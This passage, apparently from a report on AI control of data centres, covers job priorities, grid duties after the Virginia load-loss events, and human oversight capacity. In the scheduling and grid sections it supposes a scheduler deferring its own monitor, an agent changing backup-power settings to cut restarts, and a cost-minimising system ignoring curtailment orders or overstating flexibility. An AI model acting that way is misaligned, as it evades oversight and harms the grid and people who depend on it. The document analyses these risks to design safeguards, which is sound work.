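The other kinds of background work can wait for a while, but each needs its own deadline:

- **Backups.** The deadline should depend on the age of the last good copy. Delaying a daily backup by 12 hours means that a failure could destroy 36 hours of data instead of 24. In the worked schedule, a backup among the flexible jobs would run in hour 4, so the chiller failure that endangers the servers could also delay the copy.
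- **Security updates.** The risk grows from the day attackers learn of a flaw, so the deadline should run from then and be shorter for serious flaws. Updates often require a restart, which gives a scheduler a reason to keep putting them off on busy machines.
- **Log storage.** Servers hold recent records in a limited space before sending them to permanent storage. If a server writes 2 GB an hour and has room for 20 GB, then after ten hours it has to discard records or stop writing them. An investigator may later need exactly those records.

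Monitoring of the AI system itself should not be in the queue. It uses electricity and earns no revenue, so a scheduler that minimises energy use may delay it without any ill intent. A monitor that runs six hours late can't stop a mistake that takes ten minutes to overheat a hall. The monitor should run on machines and power that the scheduler doesn't control, and staff should get an alarm when its reports stop arriving.

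### Who decides what is urgent

If marking a job as urgent costs nothing extra, every customer has a reason to do it. The Chinese technology company Alibaba uses prices and quotas to discourage this. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's shared system of 155,410 AI chips, in which departments choose the priority of their own jobs. High-priority jobs cost more but have guaranteed capacity. Low-priority jobs are cheaper, but the scheduler can stop them when high-priority jobs need the chips. Low-priority jobs fill idle capacity, raising the share of chips in use by some job from 68% to 93%.

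Users still mark 99.6% of live AI services and 94.1% of training jobs as high priority, but only 1.4% of offline inference (running a finished model on a batch of data). This suggests that the labels are informative. However, users also mark 99.6% of development sessions as high priority, because programmers don't want to lose their work when a session stops.

Stopping a low-priority job isn't necessarily harmless, and it may not save much power. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Meiyi Li, 2026) estimates from the same system's records that low-priority jobs account for about 20% of the power used by computing jobs. Stopping them all would cut the site's total power by only about 6%, because the idle chips would still draw power. The records also don't show whether a job has saved its progress. If each stopped job has to repeat half an hour of work, a four-hour pause increases total energy use.

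Setting priorities by price works reasonably well between departments of one company, but between separate customers it favours whoever can pay. Service-level agreements can have the same effect. If a hospital's appointment system has a basic contract with a $500 penalty for an outage, and a games company's contract has a $50,000 penalty, a scheduler that minimises penalties will stop the hospital's system first.

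Agreements can also restrict where a job may run. Li and colleagues' work on DCoPilot describes temperature and humidity ranges that differ between tenants and change over time, so moving a job to a warmer hall could breach a contract even if the job runs correctly.

It makes sense for customers to rank their own jobs within a quota and for the operator to rank services across customers, using published criteria that include harm to third parties. The AI system should apply these rankings and have no authority to lower them. It can still point out mistakes, such as a job marked flexible that a live service depends on.

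### Whether the operator can recognise a hospital

The data centre in the grounds of the Portsmouth hospital was easy to identify, but most cases are harder. A company that rents out space may see only a tenant's power use, and a cloud provider sees an account name and some virtual machines. If a hospital buys its records software from a supplier that rents servers from someone else, the hospital's name appears nowhere in the operator's systems.

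Google's 2021 scheduler avoided the problem by treating all cloud customers' virtual machines as work that can't wait. This is a good default, but it doesn't help when cooling fails and the operator has to choose which machines to shut down. The machines' names or network traffic would be an unreliable guide, and inspecting the data on them could breach medical confidentiality.

The practical solution is for customers to register their essential services in their contracts, with evidence, and for suppliers to pass the registration on to the companies they rent from. The registration should cover particular services, since a hospital's emergency records are urgent but its yearly statistics aren't. It also has to cover what those services rely on, including login systems and the network.

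### A protected class, and why it may grow

Some jobs belong in a protected class that the scheduler may never delay or stop to save energy, because delaying them can injure people or leave staff unable to see and repair a fault. A scheduler has little data from which to estimate such harm, so a hard limit suits these jobs better than a weight balanced against energy savings, as it does for dangers to people in the plant.

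The objection to such classes is that they grow, because each customer gains by getting its jobs included while the burden falls on everyone else. In the worked schedule, protecting the deadline jobs as well as the live services cuts the carbon saving from 32% to 14%, and protecting the flexible jobs too removes it entirely. The loss of safety is more serious. If every job is protected when the chiller fails, the label gives no basis for choosing which jobs to stop, and whichever servers overheat first will shut down.

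Alibaba's experience gives the objection some support. Users there have labelled 40% of tasks as critical to the business, and the packing software is not allowed to move them. But that figure describes a single point in time, so it doesn't show that the share of critical tasks has grown. Packing was also still useful. In a replay of two months of records, the software cut the number of partly filled machines by 20.2%.

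The operator can limit the class of protected jobs by physical capacity. Together, these jobs should need no more power and cooling than the site can supply after its worst single failure, which is 8 MW in the worked schedule. Anyone who wants to add a job beyond that limit has to remove another or pay for more backup equipment. Protection should also expire unless the customer renews it.

It helps to decide separately whether a job may be moved, delayed or stopped, because few jobs need protection from all three. Alibaba's software starts a new copy of a job before shutting down the old one, so even a live service can often move without interruption. A backup can wait a few hours if it still runs before its deadline. The strictest protection can then go to a small number of jobs, such as emergency services, network control and monitoring of the scheduler itself.

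## Obligations to the electricity grid

A data centre may have to postpone jobs because the electricity grid is short of power, not only because waiting is cheaper or cleaner. This is one of several duties a large site owes to the grid. An AI system can carry out some of them, but others require a faster response than it can give.

### Five duties and their timescales

Under paid flexibility, a data centre operator agrees to use less power at certain times in return for money or a faster grid connection. Under compulsory curtailment, it must cut its load when the grid operator orders it to. Ride-through means staying connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. Ramp limits restrict how fast a site's load may rise or fall. The site must also follow the grid operator's instructions and tell it what load to expect.

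| Duty | Timescale | What an AI system can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Paid flexibility | Minutes to hours, sometimes with a day's notice | Most of it, through the job scheduler |
| Compulsory curtailment | Minutes to hours | Which jobs stop and how quickly, but not whether to comply |
| Ride-through | Milliseconds to seconds | Nothing during the event, but possibly the settings beforehand |
| Ramp limits | Seconds to minutes | When jobs start and stop, including restarts after an outage |
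| Obeying and informing the grid operator | Minutes for instructions, months for routine data | Forecasts and draft reports |

A voltage dip may last only 50 milliseconds, so a cooling controller that acts every five minutes is too slow to respond. Protection equipment therefore handles ride-through automatically, using settings that people chose months or years earlier. Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, and three times between July 2024 and July 2026, settings that suited each building caused problems for the state's grid.

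### How backup power disturbed the grid in 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230,000-volt line. Automatic controls repeatedly tried to switch the line back on, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, found that the grid's protection cleared every short circuit correctly. Each one lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and pulled the local voltage down to 25–40% of normal.

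About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid, all of it from data centres. The data centres' own equipment, not a utility, had switched them to backup power, and how long they stayed there depended on the equipment's design. A battery system usually returns the load to the grid within moments of the voltage recovering, while a system that combines a flywheel with a diesel engine usually stays on until staff switch the load back by hand.

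Some sites also count disturbances and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, staying on it until someone reconnects them to the grid. This is probably because repeated dips suggest an unreliable supply that could drain the batteries. In July 2024, the first three dips came within 16 seconds. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third and did not return for hours.

At most four of the six dips fell within any one minute, so a counting scheme set to trigger at five dips instead of three would not have triggered.

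Losing demand can be as disruptive as losing a power station. Generators must match demand continuously, so when demand suddenly falls they produce too much and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 Hz. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large generator, but not for the loss of this much demand. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and the voltage at 107% of normal. Neither was dangerous, but staff had to disconnect voltage-supporting equipment to bring the voltage down.

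### The loss of 3.8 GW in July 2026

A similar event followed on 17 February 2025, and a much larger one at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM Interconnection and Dominion Energy on the larger event. PJM runs the grid across much of the eastern US, and Dominion is the local utility. Badly tightened bolts let a connection overheat until a conductor pulled loose, causing a fault. The line's protection cleared the fault in two to three cycles (33–50 milliseconds), as designed.

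Data centres switched to backup power anyway. Their departure pushed up the voltage, and the high voltage caused more of them to leave.

Published figures for the loss differ because they measure different things:

- PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW.
- Demand in Dominion's zone fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW, a drop of 3,869 MW, or 22%.
- Dominion lists two waves of 2,970 and 1,099 MW, which add up to 4,069 MW.

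Demand elsewhere in PJM's region was also changing, which could explain the gap between the first two figures. The waves add up to more, possibly because some sites returned between them. The timings don't match either, since PJM recorded its lowest demand almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second wave. All the figures are consistent with a loss of about 3.8 GW, roughly two and a half times the loss in 2024.

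The frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its permitted range in nine of the 30 minutes that the standard allows. The data centres returned to grid power within half an hour, at an average of roughly 130 MW a minute. If they had all returned within a few seconds, they would have caused a second disturbance in the opposite direction.

In August, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reported no significant effects on reliability. In November, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) referred to "serious threats" to the grid. The two accounts can be consistent, because the grid coped that morning but may not cope with a larger loss. PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30 GW by 2030.

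NERC traced the 2024 loss to ordinary protection equipment, and PJM thinks the 2026 event probably had the same kind of cause. Neither investigation mentions AI control.

### Protecting the site or protecting the grid

Inside each building, the switch to backup power worked, because the servers kept running. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by the Amazon engineer Shalin Savalia, explains why cautious settings made sense. Moving to battery power costs a site almost nothing, whereas a rack that loses power can cost it a great deal. When data centres were a small part of demand, these switches hardly affected the grid. The industry then grew and copied the same designs across campuses, so thousands of devices now respond to one dip in the same way.

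Savalia wants operators to abandon counting schemes that keep a site off the grid for hours, and to coordinate their settings with the timing of the grid's switching. But when a site rides through a disturbance, the disturbance reaches further into the building before the backup system takes over. Some equipment also needs new firmware or a redesign that takes years, and some installed equipment can't ride through disturbances at all.

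Each site therefore has to accept a little more risk to protect everyone else. An operator has little reason to do this alone, because the risk falls on its own servers and its share of a 3.8 GW loss may be only 50 MW. This is a strong argument for a common rule.

An AI system with access to the settings can make the problem worse. For example, a language-model agent with a target of fewer server restarts could reduce them by making the backup system switch over sooner. This change wouldn't show up in the site's energy or availability figures, but it would add the site's load to the next regional loss. Software should therefore block AI systems from changing these settings. An AI system can still help by replaying recorded dips against proposed settings, which would have shown the difference between counting to three and counting to five.

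### US rules in December 2026

Texas's utility commission approved ride-through rules for data centres on 9 July 2026, and they took effect on 1 August, according to Savalia. Senate Bill 6, which the state passed in 2025, requires loads of at least 75 MW that connect after that year to be able to cut their demand when the grid operator has to shed load.

Elsewhere, most of the rules are still proposals. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued an alert, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), that asks the companies that plan and run the grid to take seven actions:

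1. Specify the data they need from data centres, including backup-power settings and how fast the load can change.
2. Study how much load each area can take, and which faults could make a dangerous amount of it disappear.
3. Widen the list of changes that trigger a new study to include growth, new electrical settings and a significantly different use of the site.
4. Test each site when it connects, if possible with the computers running and the voltage 10% above and below normal.
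5. Correct weaknesses on the grid that would interrupt supply to data centres after ordinary faults, and work with the sites on ride-through.
6. Install devices that record how each site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication with data centres and issue instructions to prevent emergencies.

Grid companies had to report back on the alert by 3 August, but it isn't binding on them and isn't addressed to data centres. Its third action still matters for AI systems, because converting a hall from data storage to AI training, or letting software change the hall's power settings, could make the grid operator's studies of that site out of date.

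The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, has set deadlines for binding standards. Under its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on 16 July, six days before the largest of the Virginia events, NERC had to file a first set by 31 December 2026 and has to file a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

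Walton (*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026) reported in mid-October that the first set of standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. The standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more. An earlier draft set the threshold at 20 MW. The 50 MW threshold leaves a gap, because ten 40 MW sites could together drop 400 MW of load without any of them having to register.

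Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. NERC's first set doesn't specify which dips a data centre must ride through, and Wharton expects that requirement in 2027. PJM's proposal covers ride-through for computing loads of 50 MW or more, and PJM wants it to take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before operating, and existing ones would have at least a year.

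*PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) quotes FERC's concern in June that PJM's rules set neither ride-through nor ramp-rate requirements. PJM's November proposal addresses ride-through but leaves ramp rates for later. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other grid operators also filed plans that month, some of which focused on flexible load.

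### What sites would have to record, report and obey

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the August drafts of NERC's three new standards. The first, CLO-001, covers data for grid studies, including each site's settings for disconnection and recovery and the expected behaviour of its computers. Owners would have to update this data at least every 13 months, and sooner after certain changes. If an AI scheduler makes a steady load vary with the electricity price, it changes the behaviour that the data describes, so the operator should report the scheduler before switching it on.

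CLO-002 requires sites to comply with the grid operator's instructions. It also requires training for spoken instructions given by one person to another, so the draft assumes that somebody at the data centre can take a call. An AI system can work out how to carry out an instruction, but the site still needs a person to receive it, confirm it and find out why it isn't working.

CLO-003 requires three kinds of fault recording. Data centre owners must log when their circuit breakers open and close. Whoever owns the main transformer must record the detailed electrical signal during a fault and, separately, how the site responds throughout a disturbance. Owners must synchronise the clocks used for these records and hand the records over on request. If a recorder fails, its owner must repair it and submit a plan to correct the problem.

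Load and voltage records from a site's transformer would make it easier to tell whether protection equipment or software reduced the load. If the load drops to zero within milliseconds of a voltage dip, protection equipment is the likely cause. If it declines over ten minutes while the voltage stays normal, a scheduler or an operator probably reduced it. Investigators would also need the site's software logs, because the transformer records can't show which program gave the command or why.

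### The European Union's demand connection code

The European Union adopted binding technical rules for large electricity users in 2016, a decade before NERC's drafts. Its network code on demand connection, Regulation 2016/1388, applies mainly to new sites connected directly to the transmission grid, whether data centres or factories. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 Hz, these sites must be able to stay connected indefinitely between 49 and 51 Hz. On lines between 110,000 and 300,000 volts, they must also be able to do so at 90% to 111.8% of the reference voltage.

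The code would have covered part of what happened in Virginia in 2024. The 107% voltage was within its range, so a European site would have had to stay connected. But the range's lower limit is 90%, and the code as adopted doesn't specify how long a data centre must withstand a sudden dip to 25–40%, which is what started the transfers in Virginia. The later ride-through rules from Texas and PJM deal with such dips more directly.

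### A field trial of flexible computing

Cutting power on request is much easier for software than ride-through, because there is time to choose which jobs to slow. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix, Arizona. The start-up Emerald AI, which sells the scheduling software, tested it on a cluster of 256 AI chips in a commercial data centre. In response to signals about peak electricity demand, the software slowed or paused flexible jobs. It cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours and kept the jobs within agreed performance limits.

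The trial needed no extra batteries, and it ran on real hardware, which makes it stronger evidence than a simulation. But it was small, since a cluster of that size draws well under a megawatt. The researchers also assembled a representative mix of jobs instead of using customers' live workloads. The 25% figure applies to the cluster, not the whole building.

The earlier figures from ordinary operation are lower, at 8% in one Google cluster and an estimated 6% across an Alibaba site if every low-priority job stopped. Slowing chips down, or switching them off instead of leaving them idle, can save more. An operator therefore shouldn't promise the grid 25% based on the Phoenix trial. It should test its own mix of jobs at several times of day and promise only the reduction it can count on.

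### Testing the duties: a curtailment order in a heatwave

Electricity demand most needs to fall during heatwaves, when cooling plants also have the least margin. For July 2026, PJM (2026) lists six actions to reduce load and two warnings about emergency use of backup generators. ReliabilityFirst describes the warning of 2 July, when PJM's demand probably set a record. PJM never followed that warning with an order, which would have required large sites to be ready to switch to their generators within 15 minutes.

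Suppose a site draws 40 MW, of which computing takes 30 MW, cooling 8 MW and everything else 2 MW. On a very hot afternoon, the grid operator orders it to cut its demand by 8 MW within 15 minutes and hold the reduction for three hours.

Cutting only the cooling would mean switching all of it off, and the halls would overheat within minutes. Even a partial cut would use up margin that the heat has already reduced. A learned cooling controller that received the power target on its own might do this, because cooling is the only load it can change.

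Cutting computing works much better. If each megawatt of computing saved also saves 0.2 MW of cooling, a cut of 6.7 MW, or 22%, is enough. If the chillers can barely keep up and have to stay at full power, the scheduler needs to cut 8 MW of computing, or 27%. Either way, the servers give off less heat, so the cut helps the grid and restores some of the cooling margin. The conflict largely disappears when the order goes to the scheduler first and the cooling controller adjusts cooling as the load falls.

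Switching to generators is riskier. In the earlier example, a hall that started at 27 °C reached its 35 °C limit 160 seconds after losing cooling. If the change of supply stops the chillers and they take three minutes to restart, that hall overheats. Cutting its computing by 11% beforehand extends the time to exactly three minutes, and cutting it by 25% extends it to 213 seconds. Fifteen minutes is enough for staff to make that cut and start the generators first. If the equipment allows, they can then transfer the load without interrupting the cooling. Chilling the hall in advance would also delay overheating, but it would increase the site's demand when the grid is short of power.

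The case is harder when nearly all the work belongs to live services. If only 2 MW is flexible and the generators aren't available, the site can't comply without stopping services that people depend on. TOP-001, an existing standard that Meier says the new draft draws on, excuses a grid company from following an instruction if doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The company has to tell the grid operator promptly, because the operator then needs to find the power elsewhere.

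An AI system shouldn't invoke such an exception on its own. It can calculate how much the site can cut, how soon and for how long, and give those figures to the person who speaks to the grid operator. It should also update them continuously in hot weather, so that staff find out about a shortfall before an order arrives.

The agent also needs to plan for the end of the order. A three-hour cut of 6.7 MW leaves about 20 MWh of computing to catch up on. Running it all as soon as the order ends would add heat on a hot evening and could breach a ramp limit. Spreading it over ten hours would add only 2 MW. The plan should also include the power that batteries draw as they recharge.

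### Testing the duties: many controllers and one price

A controller that works well at one data centre can be dangerous when many use it. Suppose forty data centres run the same software, each with 25 MW of flexible jobs. The software stops these jobs when electricity costs more than $200 per MWh and restarts them when it costs less. The price updates every five minutes and would be $220 if no site responded. When all forty sites stop their jobs, demand falls by 1,000 MW and the price drops to $170, so they all restart and the price returns to $220. Demand therefore rises or falls by 1,000 MW every five minutes.

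At $220, all forty sites stop their flexible jobs and demand drops by 1,000 MW at once. The price falls to $170, so all the sites restart at the next update, which pushes the price back to $220. Demand then swings every five minutes by 1,000 MW, about two-thirds of the load lost in Virginia in 2024. Each controller has followed its instructions, and a test at any single site would not have revealed the problem, because one site's 25 MW barely moves the price.

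If the sites restart only when the price falls below $150, the cycle stops, but the first sudden loss of 1,000 MW remains. Giving sites different price thresholds reduces the swings only if the thresholds are far enough apart. Thresholds spread evenly between $170 and $220 still produce the full swing, because every site stops at the higher price and restarts at the lower one. If the range is widened to between $120 and $320, the number of stopped sites starts at twenty, drops to fifteen and settles at sixteen, a response of 400 MW, with the price at $200.

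Ramp limits and random delays make the change more gradual. Spreading the first response over 20 minutes turns a drop of 1,000 MW into a decline of 50 MW a minute. The limits have to account for the number of sites, because a limit of 5 MW a minute, which seems cautious for one data centre, allows a combined change of 200 MW a minute across forty.

The same pattern occurred in the Virginia events, where simple protection devices responded to a shared voltage signal. Learned controllers could make the pattern harder to spot, because two sites with different software may still respond at nearly the same moment if both learned from the same price history. A faulty update from one supplier could also reach dozens of sites in one night.

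No individual data centre operator can see the combined effect of many sites running the same software. The grid operator can see total demand, and the software supplier knows how many megawatts its product controls. Suppliers should therefore give that figure to grid operators and install updates at a few sites at a time. Meier reports that a NERC working group is planning a requirement to study what happens when clusters of computing load disconnect and reconnect together. Those studies should cover sites that act together because they run the same software, as well as sites that respond to the same grid voltage.

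### Limits or costs

An operator could build grid duties into an AI system's goal by adding any penalty for breaking them to the electricity bill. But a system that minimises cost will then break a duty whenever the penalty is cheaper than compliance. Suppose a site is ordered to cut 20 MW for four hours, or 80 MWh, and would pay $1,000 for every MWh it fails to cut. Ignoring the order would cost $80,000. Obeying it would mean switching off about 14,300 AI chips, if each accounts for 1.4 kW, and at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour the operator would lose about $171,000.

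If the grid operator has to cut off other customers instead, and losing supply costs them $10,000 per MWh, those customers lose $800,000, ten times what the data centre pays. A penalty above about $2,140 per MWh would make this controller comply, but that threshold changes with the rental price of chips.

An economist might argue that the penalty for ignoring an order should equal the harm, which is a good reason to raise penalties that are too low. If both were $10,000 per MWh, a site would ignore an order only when its computing was worth more than the supply that others lost, and ignoring it might then be the better outcome. The argument works less well for grid emergencies, because the harm from one site's refusal depends on what everyone else does. A refusal to shed 20 MW makes no difference when the grid has power to spare, but when reserves have run out it could contribute to a blackout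 costing far more than any contract allows for. No fixed price fits both cases, and the grid operator needs to know within minutes how much load sites will actually shed.

Compulsory curtailment should therefore be a limit on the site's power that the AI system can't trade against revenue. Software can enforce most of it by capping the power of individual processors, although the site's total power use must still be partly forecast. The limit should rank above ordinary service-level agreements, and operators should write that into their contracts so that complying with the limit doesn't count as a breach. It should not override the protection of people, or force the software to stop services in the protected class unless staff decide to.

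A limit also suits ramp rates, since the scheduler controls when most jobs start. The AI system should not control ride-through settings or decide whether to give the grid operator accurate data. If overstating a site's flexibility could save money, the system would have an incentive to do so.

Paid flexibility is voluntary. Before making an offer, an AI system can reasonably weigh the payment against the cost of delaying jobs, and decline if the price is too low. Once the grid operator has accepted the offer and is relying on it, the system should treat the promised reduction in power use as binding for the period it covers. Otherwise it will make the reduction on mild days, when delaying jobs costs little, but not during the heatwave that the grid operator was paying to prepare for.

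## Whether people can keep up with the system

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on engineers to approve settings outside the familiar range, find out why no permitted action exists, and take the grid operator's calls. How well they can do this depends on oversight capacity, meaning how many of a system's decisions people can understand, check and reverse in the time available. An AI system can use up all of this capacity while staying within every temperature and power limit.

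### What oversight capacity depends on

The number of decisions matters because each one takes somebody's attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for software acting faster than people can review its actions, and warns that the problem can go unnoticed until something fails.

Any human check has to finish before the harm occurs. In the earlier illustration of a cooling failure, the cooler hall took 220 seconds to overheat and the warmer one took 160. Suppose a technician needs one minute to notice the fault, two to find the cause and half a minute to restore the cooling. The total is 210 seconds, which is ten seconds before the cooler hall overheats but 50 seconds after the warmer one does. Running a hall warmer therefore leaves people less time to intervene, as well as reducing the temperature margin.

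Reviewers also need clear reasons for a decision. Someone who sees only "pump 3: 71%" can't tell a good setting from a bad one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents. In 31 of them, the agent asked for approval by showing a command without its effects. Skill can make up for some of the missing information, since an experienced mechanical engineer may see at once that a valve position makes no sense.

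People need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. If a sensor reads too low, a technician who looks at the controller's screen will make the same mistake as the controller. *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026) describes how engineers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant trusted a faulty panel light in 1979 without checking the equipment behind it, and their attempted fix led to a partial meltdown. Data centre managers have told the Uptime Institute that some staff concentrated so hard on scanning QR codes that they missed visible fuel leaks and swollen, smelly batteries.

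Supervising an agent can narrow people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised a web agent fell for manipulative designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks, but they looked mainly at the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

People can oversee a system in three ways. They can approve each action before it happens, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". They can watch while the system acts and step in when something looks wrong, which engineers call having a human "on the loop". Or they can let it act alone and review the records hours or days later.

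TechTarget's *Balancing automation with human oversight in AI data centers* recommends that people approve actions that are irreversible or have a large impact, and watch routine actions that staff can undo. It would let software act without live supervision only when the risk is low and monitoring is good. Taking a chiller out of service would then need approval, while moving a water setpoint by half a degree would only need someone watching. Any test of whether an action is reversible has to include the plant's response, because an engineer can restore a setpoint in a second but the hall may take much longer to cool down.

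Most AI agents in use still work under close supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A cooling controller with twelve settings can make more than ten changes in a single cycle.

### Illustration: a day of checking

A controller that chooses 12 settings every five minutes, as BCOOLER does, makes 3,456 choices a day. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, checking a day's choices would take 28.8 hours, so one person could not keep up even by working around the clock.

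Keeping up would take about 202 hours of work a week, or five full-time staff working without breaks. If each cost $80,000 a year, the operator would spend $400,000 a year on checking. The 0.1 MW saving in the earlier illustration was worth $70,000.

The load falls sharply if people check larger units:

| What staff check | Checks a day | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every setting | 3,456 | 30 seconds | 28.8 hours |
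| Each five-minute combination of settings | 288 | 1 minute | 4.8 hours |
| A plan for each eight-hour shift | 3 | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| A plan for each shift and ten departures from it | 13 | 20 minutes per plan, 5 per departure | 1 hour 50 minutes |

Reviewing a plan is useful only if the software then follows it. The plan therefore has to include ranges that the building management system can enforce, and the controller has to request permission before going outside them.

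### What Google's operators gave up

According to Gamble and Gao, Google moved from advice to direct control after operators found that carrying out the recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision" and asked whether the company could get similar savings without the manual work.

One interpretation is that automation removed useless work. The operators were copying settings from a screen into the plant's controls, which software does faster and with fewer mistakes. The other is that automation removed a check. An operator who enters a setting has to look at it, and may know that a technician is working on the pump it affects or that a nearby sensor has been unreliable all week.

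Deciding between them requires knowing how often operators rejected or changed a recommendation, and how often they were right to do so. Gamble and Gao don't give these figures. Google lost nothing by removing operators from the process if they changed two recommendations in a thousand, both needlessly, but it lost a valuable check if they changed twenty and prevented trouble in fifteen of those cases.

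The first interpretation is more likely, because nobody could study a new set of instructions every five minutes for long. But the operators complained about supervision as well as effort, so some real checking probably stopped too. Google replaced it with automatic checks and a narrower operating range, which is a fair exchange for the kinds of error that engineers had foreseen.

It is less clear what replaced the operators' judgement about unforeseen errors. Gamble and Gao report with approval that the new system's cooling methods surprised the operators, and using the cold winter water was a good idea. But staff who are surprised by good settings will also find it hard to recognise bad ones. Before making the same move, a company should have staff log every recommendation they reject and why, so that it knows what it is giving up.

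### Approval by habit

People who approve many requests soon stop reading them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run commands. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading them. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

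Anthropic used this study to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. Even so, 13.6% is a very poor result for plainly dangerous commands.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a better result from 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. The result was probably better partly because more than a third of the actions were bad, which gave people a reason to keep looking. A well-run cooling plant is more like Anthropic's experiment, with one bad action among many good ones.

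Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing to allow, forbid or be asked about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time, and about 60% of the excessive actions went through. Writing rules in advance leaves people with fewer decisions later only if the rules allow or forbid actions outright.

Some people respond to the load of approval requests by turning them off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had set the agent to act without asking, sometimes because it would otherwise have made hundreds of requests per session.

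### Watching, and floods of alarms

People can oversee an agent without having to approve its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents run without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted them more often. The technology news site The Decoder describes the increase in interruptions as small.

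*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people step in when automation fails. In the study, 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft that might come too close and left the students to decide what to do. For the other half, the software moved the aircraft itself. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automatic version caught about as many of the missed conflicts as the other group, but took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them.

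Twelve seconds is a modest delay for a hall with 160 seconds left, although a cooling fault is usually harder to diagnose than a conflict between two aircraft on a map. The effect of workload was more worrying. For each point that students' workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a conflict the automation had missed fell by a factor of about 1.75. A one-point rise in fatigue cut the odds by a factor of 1.4. These estimates are uncertain, because the participants were students and an earlier experiment had found no effect of workload. Students caught more of the conflicts the automation missed when they trusted it more than usual, perhaps because they had learned what it tended to miss.

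Plant operators rely on alarms to direct their attention. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear control rooms, reports that frequent false alarms make it harder to recognise the critical ones. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, all 14 participants from an intensive care unit mentioned alarm fatigue, and one estimated that 85% of alarms were false. If a data centre received 200 alarms in an eight-hour shift, 85% of them false, and each took two minutes to check, staff would spend 6 hours 40 minutes checking alarms, including 5 hours 40 minutes on false ones.

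AI can help by grouping and ranking alarms. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 71% of operators said they would trust a properly trained system to do this or to analyse sensor data. But staff who see only the top of a ranked list depend on the ranking, so alarms about the AI system itself should reach them by a separate route.

### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing an agent's work later removes the time pressure, but people still miss mistakes when the work appears to have succeeded. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the supplied tests didn't catch, and the researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only the basics. Participants fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated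 their confidence at four or five out of five.

Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

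An obvious failure made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden flaws that came straight after a visible one, but only one in eleven when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If data centre staff behave similarly, a near miss won't keep them careful for long.

An agent's settings might keep every temperature in range for a week while relying on a spare chiller that would not have started. The temperature log would not reveal this flaw, so reviewers need to run their own tests, such as starting the spare. They also have to check a sample of the agent's choices, since a week of twelve settings contains about 24,000 of them. The 17 software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made the results easier to review.

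### Skills and staffing

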